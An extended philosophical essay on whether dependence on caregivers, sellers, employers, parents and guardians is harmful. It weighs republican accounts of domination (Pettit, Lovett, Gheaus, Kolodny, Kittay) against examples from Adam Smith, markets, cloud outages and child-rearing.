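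These answers differ over a residential home that serves supper at five under a published rule. On Lovett's account, there is little domination if the managers always follow the rule, even though no resident had any say in it. Lovett once suggested that racial segregation in the American South might in principle have ceased to be domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, though it would have remained oppressive. That implication is a serious drawback of his definition, despite its simplicity. Pettit's account is closer to what Heumann wanted, because it requires the residents to have some control over the rule. But it requires only a share of control, so a resident who wants supper at another time must still eat at five if the neighbours all vote for it.

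Cotton complains that Lovett's definition of domination gives no guidance on which part to remove. To protect workers from a domineering boss, a state could pay a basic income that lets them resign, or it could ban contracts that give the boss arbitrary power. Either would end the domination. Cotton regards this as a defect in a theory of justice, but it also shows that republicans can be satisfied by a remedy that makes people need the provider less or by one that leaves the need unchanged and puts the provider under control. Only the second is available to someone who will always need help to wash.

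### The only bread-seller

In *Republican Families?*, Gheaus gives an example of how domination can end while the need remains. Suppose a place has only one bread-seller. If the law requires her to serve a customer, he need not depend on her "in any objectionable way". He still depends on her in the ordinary sense, because he can't get bread elsewhere and goes without if she falls ill. But he no longer needs her favour, so he can argue with her about politics and still buy bread.

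The law would have to do more than Gheaus mentions. If it only required the seller to serve everybody, she could still charge this customer triple or sell him only stale loaves. If it also required her to treat all her customers equally, she could still overcharge the whole town. Rules about price and quality could prevent most of this. The example works so well partly because such rules are easy to write for bread, and an inspector can check them by weighing a loaf and reading a price list.

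Victoria Costa, in *Is Neo-Republicanism Bad for Women?* (2013), defends Pettit's account of domination between individuals against several feminist objections. In a passage that Gheaus quotes, she argues that economic dependence, whether on a partner or on a welfare programme, is bad because it "generates vulnerability to interference". On this view, the harm lies in what the dependence exposes a person to. A wife with no income may need her husband's permission to visit her mother, and a welfare claimant may have to please whoever handles her case.

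Coffee reaches a similar view through Mary Wollstonecraft, who wrote when English law gave a wife no legal standing apart from her husband, so even a happily married woman was wholly in his power. Wollstonecraft thought it mattered to a woman to know that she was a separate person who could make her own decisions. She also thought nobody could rely on the continuing goodwill of people with unconstrained power. Coffee compares such wives to slaves who were promised freedom when their master died, only for the executors to ignore the promise when they divided the estate. On his reading of Wollstonecraft, spouses can be truly interdependent only if they start as moral and legal equals, and he doesn't conclude that they should need each other less.

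Gheaus uses an imaginary couple, Ada and Bob, to test how far law can secure this. Ada has mostly looked after the children and Bob has mostly earned the money. If they separate, she depends on him for an income and he on her for access to the children. A court could give Ada part of Bob's earnings and give Bob a right to visits. But Bob would still be free to take a more pleasant job at half the pay, which would halve Ada's share too. And Ada, who knows the children better, could influence what they think of their father without cancelling a visit.

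Gheaus doubts that their powers cancel out, even though each could retaliate, because people who hate each other will often accept some harm to themselves in order to inflict it. She contrasts their case with that of the bread-seller. A court can order someone to hand over bread or money, but it can't order a child to trust his father, or a former wife to speak well of him. The republican remedy therefore works best for help that a rule can describe. Coffee admits that the law can't compel love and intimacy, and asks only that each person have the means of protection against abuse.

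### Friedman on the power to care

The feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman objected to the republican account of domination in 2008 on the grounds that anyone able to care for a person is also able to interfere with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with carers who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, or throw someone down the stairs instead of helping them up. If this ability amounts to domination, every carer dominates the person they look after, including carers who would never consider doing harm. Friedman would restrict domination to actual or attempted arbitrary interference. Kittay likewise reserves the word for abuses of power.

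Costa replies that this leaves out people who escape interference only by working at it. A wife who has learned to soothe her husband's temper may go years without interference, but it would be odd to say that he doesn't dominate her when his power explains how she spends her evenings. Friedman could answer that the husband has interfered in the past or that his temper is a kind of threat, and in many marriages that would be true. But the wife might have learned caution from her mother's or a neighbour's marriage, before her own husband had done anything.

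Another reply is that having a power means more than being physically able to do something. A carer who would risk prison by infecting a wound can't do it at will. Laws against abuse deter it without making it impossible, and Lovett says they help to make carers who might do harm "ignorable". On this reading, republicans object only to unsupervised carers, so caring for someone is no longer suspect in itself.

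This deals well with infected wounds and falls downstairs, which are crimes, but less well with an assistant who is a little rough with a sponge, or who responds to a complaint by taking ten minutes longer over the buttons. No court would punish her, and a rulebook detailed enough to forbid such behavior would leave her unable to respond to how the woman feels that morning. Pettit can say that these things are too trivial to count, but they happen every day and to someone's body. If the woman can dismiss the assistant, she has less reason to put up with this treatment, which may partly explain why people in the American trials were much happier with workers they had hired themselves.

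Some unchecked power probably survives in any close caring relation. Gheaus accepts this and argues, mainly about parents and children, that eliminating all domination from close relationships would be undesirable, since being vulnerable to someone may be part of being intimate with them. Gheaus thereby concedes an important point to Friedman. If some domination can be worth having, we can't judge whether a relationship is good for the people in it by domination alone.

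### Simpson on combining against anyone

Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that republican freedom is impossible. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reconstruct his argument in ten steps. Republicans want the state to protect people from one another, but the state could itself dominate them, so the people must control the state. In normal times they do this through elections and other democratic procedures. If the government ignored those procedures, the people would have to resist it together, without having organised in advance. Republicans must therefore treat what an unorganised crowd could do as a real ability. But then any sufficiently large group of neighbours can gang up on any one person, whatever the law says, and only their self-restraint prevents it. Republicans deny that a kind master's self-restraint makes his slave free, so they can't say that the neighbours'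 self-restraint makes anyone free.

Lovett and Pettit reply that the argument overlooks how groups come to be able to act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the students in a lecture hall could chase out the professor if they all rushed at him, but no student has reason to expect the others to join in. In a second example, a homeless man enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, and the diners and staff can each count on the rest to help throw him out. Lovett calls the diners and staff a latent team, meaning a group that has already solved, or is about to solve, the problem of acting together. They dominate the homeless man because they are such a team, which the students are not, so the professor isn't dominated.

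Pettit draws the same line in his 2026 paper by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from the possibility of such an agent coming to exist. The bread buyer is therefore not in the power of the town's shopkeepers, because they have no arrangement for refusing her together. She would be in their power if they belonged to an association that already circulated a list of customers to refuse.

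He also answers Simpson's worry about the people as a whole. A democratic people can act together only through a limited set of ready-made plans, such as voting or challenging the government in court, and none of these lets them target a single citizen. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road jointly avoid collisions, but this doesn't give them a joint plan for attacking cyclists.

The reply defeats the claim that everyone is always dominated by everyone else, but it is less reassuring for minorities. A majority that resents paying for personal assistants needs no new plan, because it can vote for a party that promises to cut the budget. Pettit wants a constitution to bind the government to general laws, with independent courts and an equal share of popular control. He proposes that people who lose a public decision should have good reason to put it down to tough luck rather than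 ill will. But a cut to personal assistance can be worded generally and still fall almost entirely on disabled people. Laborde observes that the older writers on independence neglected the arbitrary will of a democratic majority. Pettit addresses it, but his defence depends on institutions that he only sketches.

### Kolodny on being beneath someone

Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that republicans have misidentified what people object to, which is standing below another person. Pettit sets out three forms of this subordination. A person may be subject to another's power, she may have less power than others over what third parties do, or people may, for no good reason, give her less regard than they give others, and so show her less courtesy and be less willing to serve her interests. The woman with the assistant could suffer all three. The assistant might bully her, her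 neighbours might get the council to mend the pavement when she can't, and a waiter might ask the assistant what "she" would like to eat.

On Kolodny's account, only individual human beings can subordinate one another, and the people involved must register the difference in power in some way. Either the stronger person uses the power or welcomes having it, or the weaker person submits. Submission includes feeling grateful that the other has not used the power, which many people who depend on a kind helper will recognise. Subordination is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when it is brief, limited in scope, easy to escape, or part of a deeper relationship between equals. For example, a patient under anaesthetic is completely in the surgeon's power, but only for a short time.

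Kolodny thinks republicans are wrong to object to any will that could interfere, whether a person's or an organisation's, and to worry about what might happen instead of what does. Pettit replies that having power over someone is a fact about the actual world, even if nobody uses the power. He also denies that words like "master" and "servitude" refer mainly to rank. A master usually ranks higher because he has power, and Pettit expects the people under him to complain more about the power than about the rank.

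Pettit's main example against Kolodny is the marriage of Nora and Torvald in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Law and custom give Torvald power over his wife. Pettit argues that if Nora's problem were subordination, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed and perhaps regretting his power. Nora could also solve it herself by refusing to be submissive, and others might even blame her if she didn't. If her problem is domination, only a change in Torvald's power will solve it. Pettit therefore thinks republicans can make a much stronger case for changing the law.

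This is a good reply about Nora, although Kolodny does want the state to protect spouses and employees, as Pettit acknowledges. The two seem to describe different complaints, and a dependent person can have either. If no one can take away her legal right to her care budget, she has nothing to fear from the council, but the waiter may still talk over her head. Only Kolodny's account covers that insult. Pettit's account covers an agency that can cut off her help by a decision for which no single person is responsible. Kolodny thinks it is a kind of category mistake to say that an individual ranks below a collective body, so he would have to identify the agency's officials and ask whether she ranks below them.

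### A generous provider who answers to nobody

Suppose a rich woman feeds a poor town. The food is good and always arrives. She is courteous, asks for nothing in return and would never let anyone go hungry, but nobody can make her continue or explain herself. In the removal test, she is reliable and respectful but not answerable. Republicans would say the townspeople have a complaint even while they eat well.

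The townspeople have no other food, so the woman's power over food would give her power over most of their other choices. She could feed only those who voted as she liked or kept their children out of a certain school. It isn't obvious that this would be interference, since people don't usually interfere by ending a gift. Pettit also excludes deference that comes merely from hoping for someone's affection or patronage, so the woman doesn't dominate the townspeople just because they would like her to be generous. But because people who lack necessities can be controlled in this way, Pettit wants welfare laws to guarantee them the resources they need.

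Suppose she now signs a contract that she can't cancel without long notice, an elected board sets the terms of supply, and anyone she refuses can go to court. The townspeople need her food as much as before, but republicans now have little or no complaint. Their complaint was therefore about her unchecked power, not the town's dependence. Laborde draws the same distinction when she writes that "not every dependence is dominating". She thinks the tradition Skinner describes should have denounced unequal and arbitrary power instead of personal dependence, especially since its proudly independent men relied on women to raise and feed them.

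Dependence still contributes to the harm, because the more people need a provider's help, the more the provider can make them do to get it. Republicans therefore have a reason to reduce dependence wherever nobody can control the provider, but not to think that needing help is harmful in itself.

Domination is also not always the worst thing that can happen to people. Cotton points out that Lovett's theory seems to leave out needy people as long as nobody can dominate them. Before the rich woman came, the townspeople were hungry but not in her power, and they would have been foolish to refuse her food just to stay out of it. They can reasonably accept the food and still want the contract.

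It is harder to say how much they lose if she never uses her power. Those who know about it have reason to be careful around her and to worry about who will inherit her money. But Pettit holds that people can be dominated without knowing it, and that those who find out later will see that they were not fully free. On this account, a man who believed all his life that the town owned the food was less free than he thought, though it is hard to point to anything else that went worse for him.

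## Whether reliance on distant producers shows that dependence is harmless

Real towns seldom depend on one rich woman for their food. Farmers, hauliers and shopkeepers supply it, and most of them never meet the people who eat it. Hardly anyone feels worse off for this. One could therefore argue that dependence is not harmful in itself, because everyone in a modern economy depends on strangers for food, power and medicine without being harmed.

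The argument is valid, since one harmless case would refute the claim that dependence always harms. But for the premise about harm to be true, the city dweller must lose nothing at all by needing other people's bread. Gaining more from the bread trade than she loses isn't enough, because a harm can be worth accepting. The premise that everyone depends on strangers is also ambiguous, because it could mean depending on all the strangers together or on each of them.

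Adam Smith gave the best-known description of reliance on distant producers in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). His opening chapter, *Of the Division of Labor*, traces a labourer's coarse woollen coat back to a shepherd, a wool-sorter, a dyer, a spinner and a weaver. Sailors carried the dye, and making the shears that clipped the wool required a miner, a charcoal-burner and a smith. Smith concludes that the poorest person in a civilised country needs the help of "many thousands" to live as he does.

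People accept dependence on distant producers because it makes them much richer. Adam Smith saw ten poorly equipped men make about 48,000 pins in a day, or 4,800 each, by dividing the work. Working alone and untrained, none of them could have made 20 in a day.

The labourer is far from self-sufficient, yet he needs nobody's permission to put on his coat. Pettit distinguishes independency from self-sufficiency to allow for such people. The labourer's situation is good evidence against Rousseau's claim that anyone who needs others' help is weak and wretched.

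The labourer's case is much weaker evidence about dependence on a particular provider. He needs shepherds, but he hardly depends on any one of them, and they have no way of deciding together to stop supplying him. Someone who thinks dependence is harmful in itself can reply that the labourer is unharmed because he depends so little on anyone in particular. His case is no evidence about the infant, who depends on one or two people for everything.

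### Smith on servants and retainers

Smith himself thought some dependence did great damage. In *Of Police*, part of his lectures on jurisprudence, he says, "Nothing tends so much to corrupt mankind as dependency," while explaining why some cities had more crime than others. Paris had volumes of police regulations and a killing almost every night, he says, while London had two or three regulations and only three or four killings a year. He attributed the difference to French nobles keeping far more servants, who turned to crime when dismissed. He gave the same explanation for Edinburgh having more crime than Glasgow, where hardly anyone kept more than one servant.

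These comparisons are poor evidence, because the cities differed in many ways besides their servants. They also don't show that dependence corrupts people's characters. A footman who steals because he has lost his job and can't otherwise eat may have been honest while he had it. Losing his only source of income harmed him.

Book III of *The Wealth of Nations* better explains how dependence gives one person power over another. Where there was little trade, a great landowner had nothing to buy with his surplus corn, so he used it to feed people. If it would feed a thousand men, he kept a thousand, and they had to obey him because they had nothing to give in return. His tenants were no freer than these men. In the Scottish Highlands, a family might pay half a crown or a sheep for land that supported it. The low rent added to the landowner's power, because the family lived on his generosity and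 could lose the land whenever he chose.

Smith's example is Cameron of Lochiel, a Highland gentleman whose rents never exceeded £500 a year. Without any legal authority, he tried his people for crimes, reportedly very fairly, and in 1745 he led 800 of them into a rebellion. Republicans would say that his fairness didn't make those people free, and the rebellion suggests how much he could ask of them.

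In Smith's history, trade ended this power by giving landowners something else to spend their money on. He writes that they gave up what would have fed a thousand men for a year, and the authority that came with it, for a pair of diamond buckles. A rich man who buys buckles may help to support as many people as his ancestors fed, but he provides perhaps a tenth of one worker's living and less than a thousandth of another's, so they could all manage without him. A tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them".

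The landowners also wanted higher rents to pay for their luxuries, and tenants would agree only in return for long leases. A tenant with such a lease paid more than his grandfather had, but he was freer because he owed his landlord nothing beyond what the lease and the law required.

Smith thought that by far the most important effect of commerce was the end of "servile dependency", and the liberty and security that came with it. In Liberty Fund's *Why Adam Smith Embraced Commercial Society*, Dennis Rasmussen stresses that this required a strong government as well as trade. On Smith's account, hunters were independent because they had almost nothing to own or fight over, but they were desperately poor. People in commercial societies can be both independent and rich, but only if courts are strong enough to enforce the law against the wealthy.

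The change was worse for people who lost their livelihoods. Landowners dismissed their retainers and removed tenants they no longer needed, and Smith mentions complaints that the countryside was emptying. In his lectures he says that when English nobles turned out their retainers, the men had no way to live except by robbery. A retainer who became a tradesman could depend on many customers instead of one master, but one who found no customers lost his master's support and had no income to replace it.

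Not every tradesman felt free. Smith describes craftsmen in North America who gave up good wages as soon as they could afford land. A craftsman there felt that he was "the servant of his customers", whereas a planter who lived off his own land was "independent of all the world". The planter did not have to please customers, though he still risked a bad harvest. The craftsman's feeling is some evidence that needing many people can itself be unwelcome. But he may equally have disliked taking orders, since even a craftsman with many customers has to make what each one asks for.

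### What makes it safe to need a baker

Smith explains in *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour* that people in a civilised society can't rely on flattery, because each of them needs the help of "great multitudes" and a whole life is hardly long enough to make a few friends. People do sometimes try to charm others into helping them, as a spaniel does when it wants food from its master's table, but to get help from so many they have to offer something in exchange. The baker sells bread out of self-interest, so a customer can be dull or disagreeable as long as he pays.

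Depending on others for bread works well because there are many bakers and each needs customers. A baker who insults people will lose them to the shop down the road. It also helps that the customer can enforce a bargain. If she pays in advance for a wedding cake that never arrives, she can get her money back without pleading for it.

Money matters too, because any seller will accept it. Smith points out that even a beggar doesn't depend on charity for each thing he needs. He takes the coin one man gives him and buys food from another, so the giver doesn't decide what he eats. If the giver handed out vouchers for his own shop instead, the beggar would get as much help but would have to stay on good terms with the giver.

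Having many bakers in town doesn't help a customer if they all refuse to serve people of her religion. Taylor (2013) argues in *Market Freedom as Antipower* that competition tends to end discrimination, because a firm that doesn't discriminate can profit by dealing with people its rivals mistreat. But this assumes that nobody will punish the firm for doing so. Even an unprejudiced baker might refuse to serve her out of self-interest if the other bakers' customers would boycott any shop that did.

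### What a refusal costs

The harm from losing a seller depends on how many others there are, as an invented example shows. Suppose a household spends £100 a week on food and could spend up to £400 if it had to. One day its usual shop refuses to serve it. If there are fifty shops nearby, the household walks to another with the same prices and loses perhaps £1 a week in time. If there are three, the best alternative charges £112 for the same food and the bus costs £3, so the household loses £15 a week. If there is only one, the household goes without food. It would have paid another £300 a week to avoid that, so it loses at least £300 a week, and that figure hardly measures what it is like to go hungry.

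| Shops within reach | What the household does | Weekly loss |
|---|---|---:|
| Fifty | Walks to another shop with the same prices | £1 |
| Three | Takes the bus to a dearer shop | £15 |
| One | Goes without food | At least £300 |

The loss also limits what the shopkeeper can demand. Suppose he tells the household to take a political poster out of its window. With fifty shops, the household will obey only if it would rather lose the poster than £1 a week. With one shop, he could make it take down the poster and pay a much higher price, and he could probably dictate how the family votes. The household depends on others for the same amount of food in both cases.

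The shopkeeper's need for customers gives the household only limited protection. If he has a thousand customers and makes £5 a week from each, losing this household costs him a thousandth of his profit, however many rivals he has, so he can easily do without it. If there are fifty shops, he has no reason to make the threat, because the household would leave and he would lose the £5. But if his is the only shop, the threat will probably work and cost him nothing. So a seller's need for trade protects people mainly when they can buy elsewhere. A law that requires the only seller to serve everyone can also provide some of this protection, as Gheaus's bread-seller example showed.

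Having three shops to choose from also protects a household less than it seems to if the owners can easily agree on whom to refuse. If all three refuse the household, it is no better off than if the only shop had refused it.

Accidents can have the same effect. Suppose each shop has a one in a hundred chance of closing in a given week. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all three close in the same week is one in a million. But if all three get their food from one warehouse, and the warehouse has a one in a hundred chance of closing, the household's risk goes back up to slightly more than one in a hundred. The people who use the shops may not know the warehouse exists.

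### When many sellers share one supplier

Cloud computing works somewhat like that warehouse. Businesses rent computers and storage from large providers instead of running their own, so many services that look separate to customers use the same machines. The market analysts Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29% of the world cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%.

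On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's systems in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for much of the day. Amazon reported that a timing error in its software had emptied the record other computers use to find one of its main databases. People had trouble using the messaging apps Snapchat and Signal, and some customers of Lloyds, a British bank, couldn't get into their accounts. A Lloyds customer could have opened an account at another bank beforehand, but she couldn't easily have known whether that bank also relied on Amazon.

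The outage is an example of exposure to another's failure, not of anyone using power over these people, because nobody had refused to serve them. Most of them lost a few hours, and Amazon had good reason to fix the fault quickly. But some of the affected businesses could do little to avoid the risk. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said afterwards that a service like hers had no real choice beyond three or four companies. A business can rent from two providers, but then it pays twice and has to write software that runs on both. Buying cloud computing is therefore much less like buying bread than one might think from the number of websites.

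Jobs can be concentrated in the same way. Taylor's example is Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda Copper Mining Company dominated the labour market in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A sole employer can pay workers less than they add to its revenue, because they have nowhere else to work. Taylor calls any pay beyond what the employer has to offer "a kind of discretionary charity". Workers who receive it depend on the employer's good will, much as the Highland tenants depended on the landowner's for their low rents.

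Taylor would use competition law to break up such power, and would give workers money to move or a basic income so that they could leave. Where employers do compete, he would let them dismiss people without giving a reason, because a dismissed worker could find an equally good job elsewhere. This holds in his model of a perfect market but seldom in real life. Changing jobs is harder than changing bakers, because it may mean selling a house and moving children to another school. Employees also usually depend on one employer at a time, not on a thousand customers. Rasmussen notes that they are at least unlikely to follow their employer into battle, as serfs had to follow their lords, but employees with less to fear than serfs may still be afraid to complain.

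### Farmers and carers

Kittay thinks the Americans with Disabilities Act wrongly views care instrumentally, the way most of us view our dependence on farmers. We rarely meet farmers, and we only have to pay a middleman who pays them. A carer, by contrast, shares the life of the person she looks after and directly controls its small details. Middlemen in care also decide whether a person gets help and what kind, whereas a grocer doesn't ask customers to prove that they need food.

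A government could make the middlemen in care more like grocers. The American cash allowances did this in part, although officials still decided who qualified and how much they got. The gains in satisfaction suggest that relying on others for care had differed from relying on them for bread partly because of how public programmes organised care.

A carer who is physically present is harder to replace than a distant producer, even when there are many others to choose from. Suppose an adult who needs help to wash can choose between fifty agencies. Once an assistant has lifted her halfway out of the bath, she depends on that assistant alone to finish the job, and for those few minutes she can't switch to another agency, even if they quarrel.

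She could hire five assistants so that she depends less on each, as Smith's tradesman depends less on each of his customers. This would protect her if one fell ill. But she would have to let five people see her undressed and teach each of them how to move her without hurting her, while a tradesman loses nothing by having more customers. It can be worth depending heavily on one person who does the job well. People who buy bread seldom face that choice, so we can learn little from their comfort with needing farmers about whether she has a complaint.

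### Markets that nobody controls

Some critics deny that relying on the market is harmless, even for people who buy bread. In an interview with Polychroniou, the political theorist William Clare Roberts speaks of the "impersonal domination of the market", which he thinks transforms the other kinds of domination people experience. The idea comes from Karl Marx. According to Bruno Leipold, whose book on Marx is the subject of Spectre's *Marx's Republican Communism*, Marx extended the republican complaint about one person's arbitrary power to power that works through property and market forces.

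Suppose a drought abroad doubles the price of a baker's flour. Her customers won't accept higher prices, so she dismisses her assistant and works nights. Nobody ordered her to, and her landlord, her miller and her rivals are under similar pressure. The critics say that she and her assistant are still at the mercy of the market, and that Smith only replaced dependence on a known lord with dependence on a power they can't identify.

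Taylor replies that nobody in a competitive market has the discretion that makes power arbitrary. A miller who overcharges will lose the baker's business, and prices are public and apply to everyone, rather like laws. He admits that some readers will find it odd to call people free because none of them can influence prices. He answers that voters can reasonably leave some decisions to a mechanism they approve of and can supervise, as when a town allots school places by lottery.

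The political scientist Chiara Cordelli agrees with part of this. In the Blog of the APA's *Who Controls the Future?* (2026), she calls impersonal domination "conceptually incoherent", since domination involves one party having superior standing over another and a market is not a party. Even large investors, she argues, have no shared plan, so they aren't a group that could dominate anyone. But she thinks private investment causes a different harm. It largely determines whether a society will have enough public transport, clean energy or care for old people, and no one has chosen the result, so citizens live in a world they can't regard as their own work. Cordelli calls this alienation and says it affects investors too.

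She also rejects Taylor's appeal to voters. On her view, democratic decisions have authority partly because people need to feel at home in the society they make together, so a vote for an alienating system undermines its own authority. This seems too strong, because voters who leave bread to the market but could vote to subsidise it next year keep some authorship of the result. Her argument works better against long-term investment, where by the time voters object, the motorway has already been built instead of the railway. But it gives shoppers little reason to regret depending on farmers for wheat.

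Rousseau's distinction between dependence on things and dependence on people helps here, because a price that nobody can change by charm or anger is in that respect like a river. But Rousseau is an awkward source to cite in support of Smith, since he despised commerce and called finance "a slave's word". The comparison with a river is also imperfect, because a legislature can't prevent a drought but can subsidise flour or pay people who lose their jobs. If the baker's assistant goes hungry, he may have no complaint against the baker or the miller but a good one against a government that could have helped him and didn't.

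The criticism is more troubling when it concerns people who own nothing but their ability to work. They can leave any one employer but not all of them. Competing employers may have no joint power to refuse anyone, so this isn't quite the same as working for Anaconda, but these people still have little choice except to take orders from someone. Taylor's basic income would give them another choice. A woman who lived on it would rely on other people's work for all her food and on the government for the money to buy it. She would contribute less to the economy than when she had a job, but she could turn down an employer who treated her badly.

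## Whether care without accountability can be harmless: parents, guardians and colonial rulers

A basic income protects a worker by letting her leave a bad employer, but an infant can't leave anyone. Its parents decide what it eats, where it sleeps and whether it sees a doctor, mostly at home, where no official is watching. Republicans object to unchecked power even when the person who holds it is kind, which seems to put a loved baby in the same position as a slave with a kind master. Few people will believe that, so republicans have to explain what is different about parents or change their theory.

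Gheaus argues in *Having slaves and raising children* that a slave-owner persuaded by Pettit can free his slaves, but a parent who handed her child over to the state would hardly serve the child's interests. She concludes that any remedy has to come from changing how a whole society raises children.

### Arbitrary power over a child

Gheaus (2021), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, asks which account of arbitrary power could apply to children. By Pettit's recent test, power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it. Every parent would fail this test, since a two-year-old can't control her parents and would come to harm if she did. Lovett's test requires effective rules that everyone concerned knows. Parents would fail this one too, because a baby knows no rules, however tightly the law binds her parents. Lovett could allow other adults to know the rules on her behalf,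 but no set of rules could cover most of the decisions parents make in a day.

Gheaus therefore returns to Pettit's earlier account, on which power is arbitrary when it fails to track the interests of the person subject to it. Parents can then send a child to school against her will or refuse her a fifth ice cream without using arbitrary power. But Gheaus keeps the republican concern with unused power. On her definition, parents dominate a child if they could set back the child's interests with impunity, even if they never do.

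The interests she has in mind include food, safety, health care and close relationships, but also becoming able to run one's own life and making the choices one is already fit to make. So what counts as domination changes with age. A father who picks his three-year-old's bedtime is doing his job, but if he picks his fifteen-year-old's friends, he may be taking a decision that belongs to her.

By this measure, parents have more power than children need them to have. Gheaus mentions parents who refuse medical treatment that would benefit a child, circumcise a son to honour their religion, or dismiss a nanny whom the child loves and forbid her to visit. The law gives newborn babies to their biological parents without checking whether the parents can look after them, and usually takes children away only after serious abuse or neglect. Many liberal philosophers defend something like this arrangement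 partly on the grounds that adults have an interest in raising children. Gheaus rejects that defence because, outside parenthood, a benefit to the person holding power doesn't justify holding it over someone who hasn't consented.

Taken strictly, Gheaus's principle would require giving each baby to whoever would raise it best. She sees serious difficulties with this in practice, because experts keep changing their minds about what good parenting is, and because taking a child from its parents can destroy a relationship that matters greatly to the child, even if someone else would have been a better parent from the start.

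### Why inspectors can't solve the problem

Gheaus thinks that watching parents closely enough to stop them dominating their children would hurt the children. Part of her reason is practical. Nobody can write rules for looking after a feverish baby at night, and a parent who can use her judgement to help can also use it to harm, as Friedman argued about carers in general.

Parents also live with their children, so many decisions about their own lives are also decisions about the child's. A mother who loves hiking takes her son hiking, although he would prefer swimming and learn more from it. Adult friends could agree to take turns, but a small child can't agree to a compromise, so his mother has to make it for both of them. If she had to choose every outing for his sake alone, they would share much less of their lives.

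Her main reason is that scrutiny would damage intimacy. A mother who expected to justify every hug and every raised voice to an official would become guarded, and a mother who constantly inspected herself would be little better. An inspector also couldn't control some of the ways people hurt each other, because people who are close can do it by being cold.

Her claim about monitoring is psychological, and she gives little evidence for it. Many children grow up in crowded homes where a grandmother hears every quarrel, and their families can still be close. This suggests that intimacy can survive a good deal of observation by people who are part of the child's life, though an official with a file and the power to remove the child is a different kind of observer.

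Gheaus concludes that societies should reduce the domination of children as far as they can without depriving them of intimacy and adequate care. She notes that anyone who treats non-domination as an absolute limit on how people may relate to one another would have to reject this conclusion and give up intimacy between parents and children, which she finds hard to accept. She treats non-domination as one good among several, and considers the domination that remains justified but regrettable.

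It is less clear what the infant has to regret. A slave with a kind master studies his master's moods and gives up plans that might annoy him, but a six-month-old has no plans to give up and doesn't flatter her parents to keep their favour. If they never misuse their power, at worst she ran a risk that they would. A ten-year-old whose father could stop her from seeing her grandmother does have a reason to keep him pleased. The republican complaint seems to get stronger as a child develops a will that someone else could bend.

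### Breaking up monopolies of care

Gheaus most wants to remove parents' power to shut other adults out. Pettit observed that a person can come to dominate others by being the only doctor or police officer around. Gheaus argues that parents are in a similar position because they either provide all of a child's reliable care or decide who else may provide it. Schools and doctors limit this power less than they seem to, since parents can change schools or move to another town.

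At a minimum, Gheaus would let children keep up relationships with suitable adults whether or not their parents approve. A school-age child could spend Sunday morning at a museum with her teacher instead of playing sports with her parents, and a teenager who had fallen out with his parents could stay with a neighbour. She is also drawn to more ambitious schemes. The state might require all children to attend good day care from an early age, or give each child a secular godparent with a duty to offer care and a right to stay in touch.

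The other adults would notice when something was wrong and give the child somewhere else to go. Only the first helps a baby, who can't leave by herself and still depends on somebody to see the bruise and act. An older child benefits from both, and also meets people with different religions and ways of life, so no one adult has unchecked control over forming her values.

Gheaus cites research that children are safer on average in formal child care than at home. This is limited support for her scheme, because homes and nurseries differ in many ways besides the number of adults present, but it counts against the assumption that parents are always the safest people to leave in charge. Her scheme also has drawbacks, which she partly admits. Somebody would have to find enough godparents and vet them, and moving abroad for work would break more of a child's relationships than it does now.

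Gheaus would accept somewhat worse care in exchange for less domination, provided the care remained adequate. A teenager may be better off with that exchange. But it is hard to say what an infant would gain from it if she would do a little better with two devoted parents and nobody else, and they never misused their power. The main reason to give her other carers in her first year is that nobody can tell in advance which parents will be devoted.

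### Kittay on unequal power and domination

Kittay defines domination differently, so that good parents don't count as dominating their children. In *Love's Labor* she accepts that a carer and the person cared for have unequal power, but holds that inequality alone wrongs nobody. On her account, power becomes domination when someone uses it against another person's interests and for morally illegitimate purposes. A dependent person can also dominate a carer, for example by exploiting a paid carer who can't afford to lose her job.

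A hypothetical guardian controls the money of a man with a profound intellectual disability and answers to no court. For twenty years she has spent it only on him, and she always will. She doesn't dominate him on Kittay's definition, but she does on Pettit's, because only her own character has kept her from spending the money on herself. Pettit writes that parents, too, will have "subjugating power over their children" unless there are children's rights and guards against abuse, and this applies to good parents as well as bad ones.

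Gheaus agrees with Kittay that the dependent person's interests are what matter, and with Pettit that unused power can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the main disputes about domination whether it is the existence of a certain kind of power or its exercise. Palynchuk (2022), in *The Dependency Challenge to (Dispositional) Theories of Domination*, argues that theories like Pettit's deal poorly with cases of severe cognitive disability, and that theories requiring actual interference do better. The man with the guardian will always need somebody who is able to interfere with him, so if that ability is enough for domination, the term no longer distinguishes a devoted guardian from a thief.

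But Kittay's definition does not distinguish between two care homes with equally kind staff, one that relatives can visit at any hour and one that they can visit only by appointment. Neither home dominates its residents on her definition, yet a father choosing a home for his son would be right to prefer the first. Kittay can agree with him. In the Careful Thinking interview she speaks of the need to secure "non-domination on the part of those who give support", and nobody can secure that without being able to check on the carers and intervene. She and Pettit would probably both want open visiting hours, but they would disagree about whether residents of the second home have a complaint before anything goes wrong.

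The answer may depend on the resident. A man who knows nothing about the visiting rules, and would behave no differently if he did, has only been exposed to a risk, as Kittay's definition suggests. Another resident knows that complaints about the manager go to the manager. She has reason to watch what she says, and Pettit's account describes her position better.

### The stages of life Pettit leaves out

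Jørgensen (2018), in *Care and its constraints*, argues that Pettit's theory of justice is poorly suited to residents like the man, because it is designed for able-minded adults and sets aside children and old people whose minds are failing. Pettit calls non-domination a "gateway good", meaning that a state can't secure it without securing much else. People can't stand up to one another unless they have housing, medical care, and support in disability and old age, so he thinks the state should provide these up to the level people need to stand up to one another as citizens. Jørgensen reads Pettit as making that level an upper limit too, since providing more would be paternalistic.

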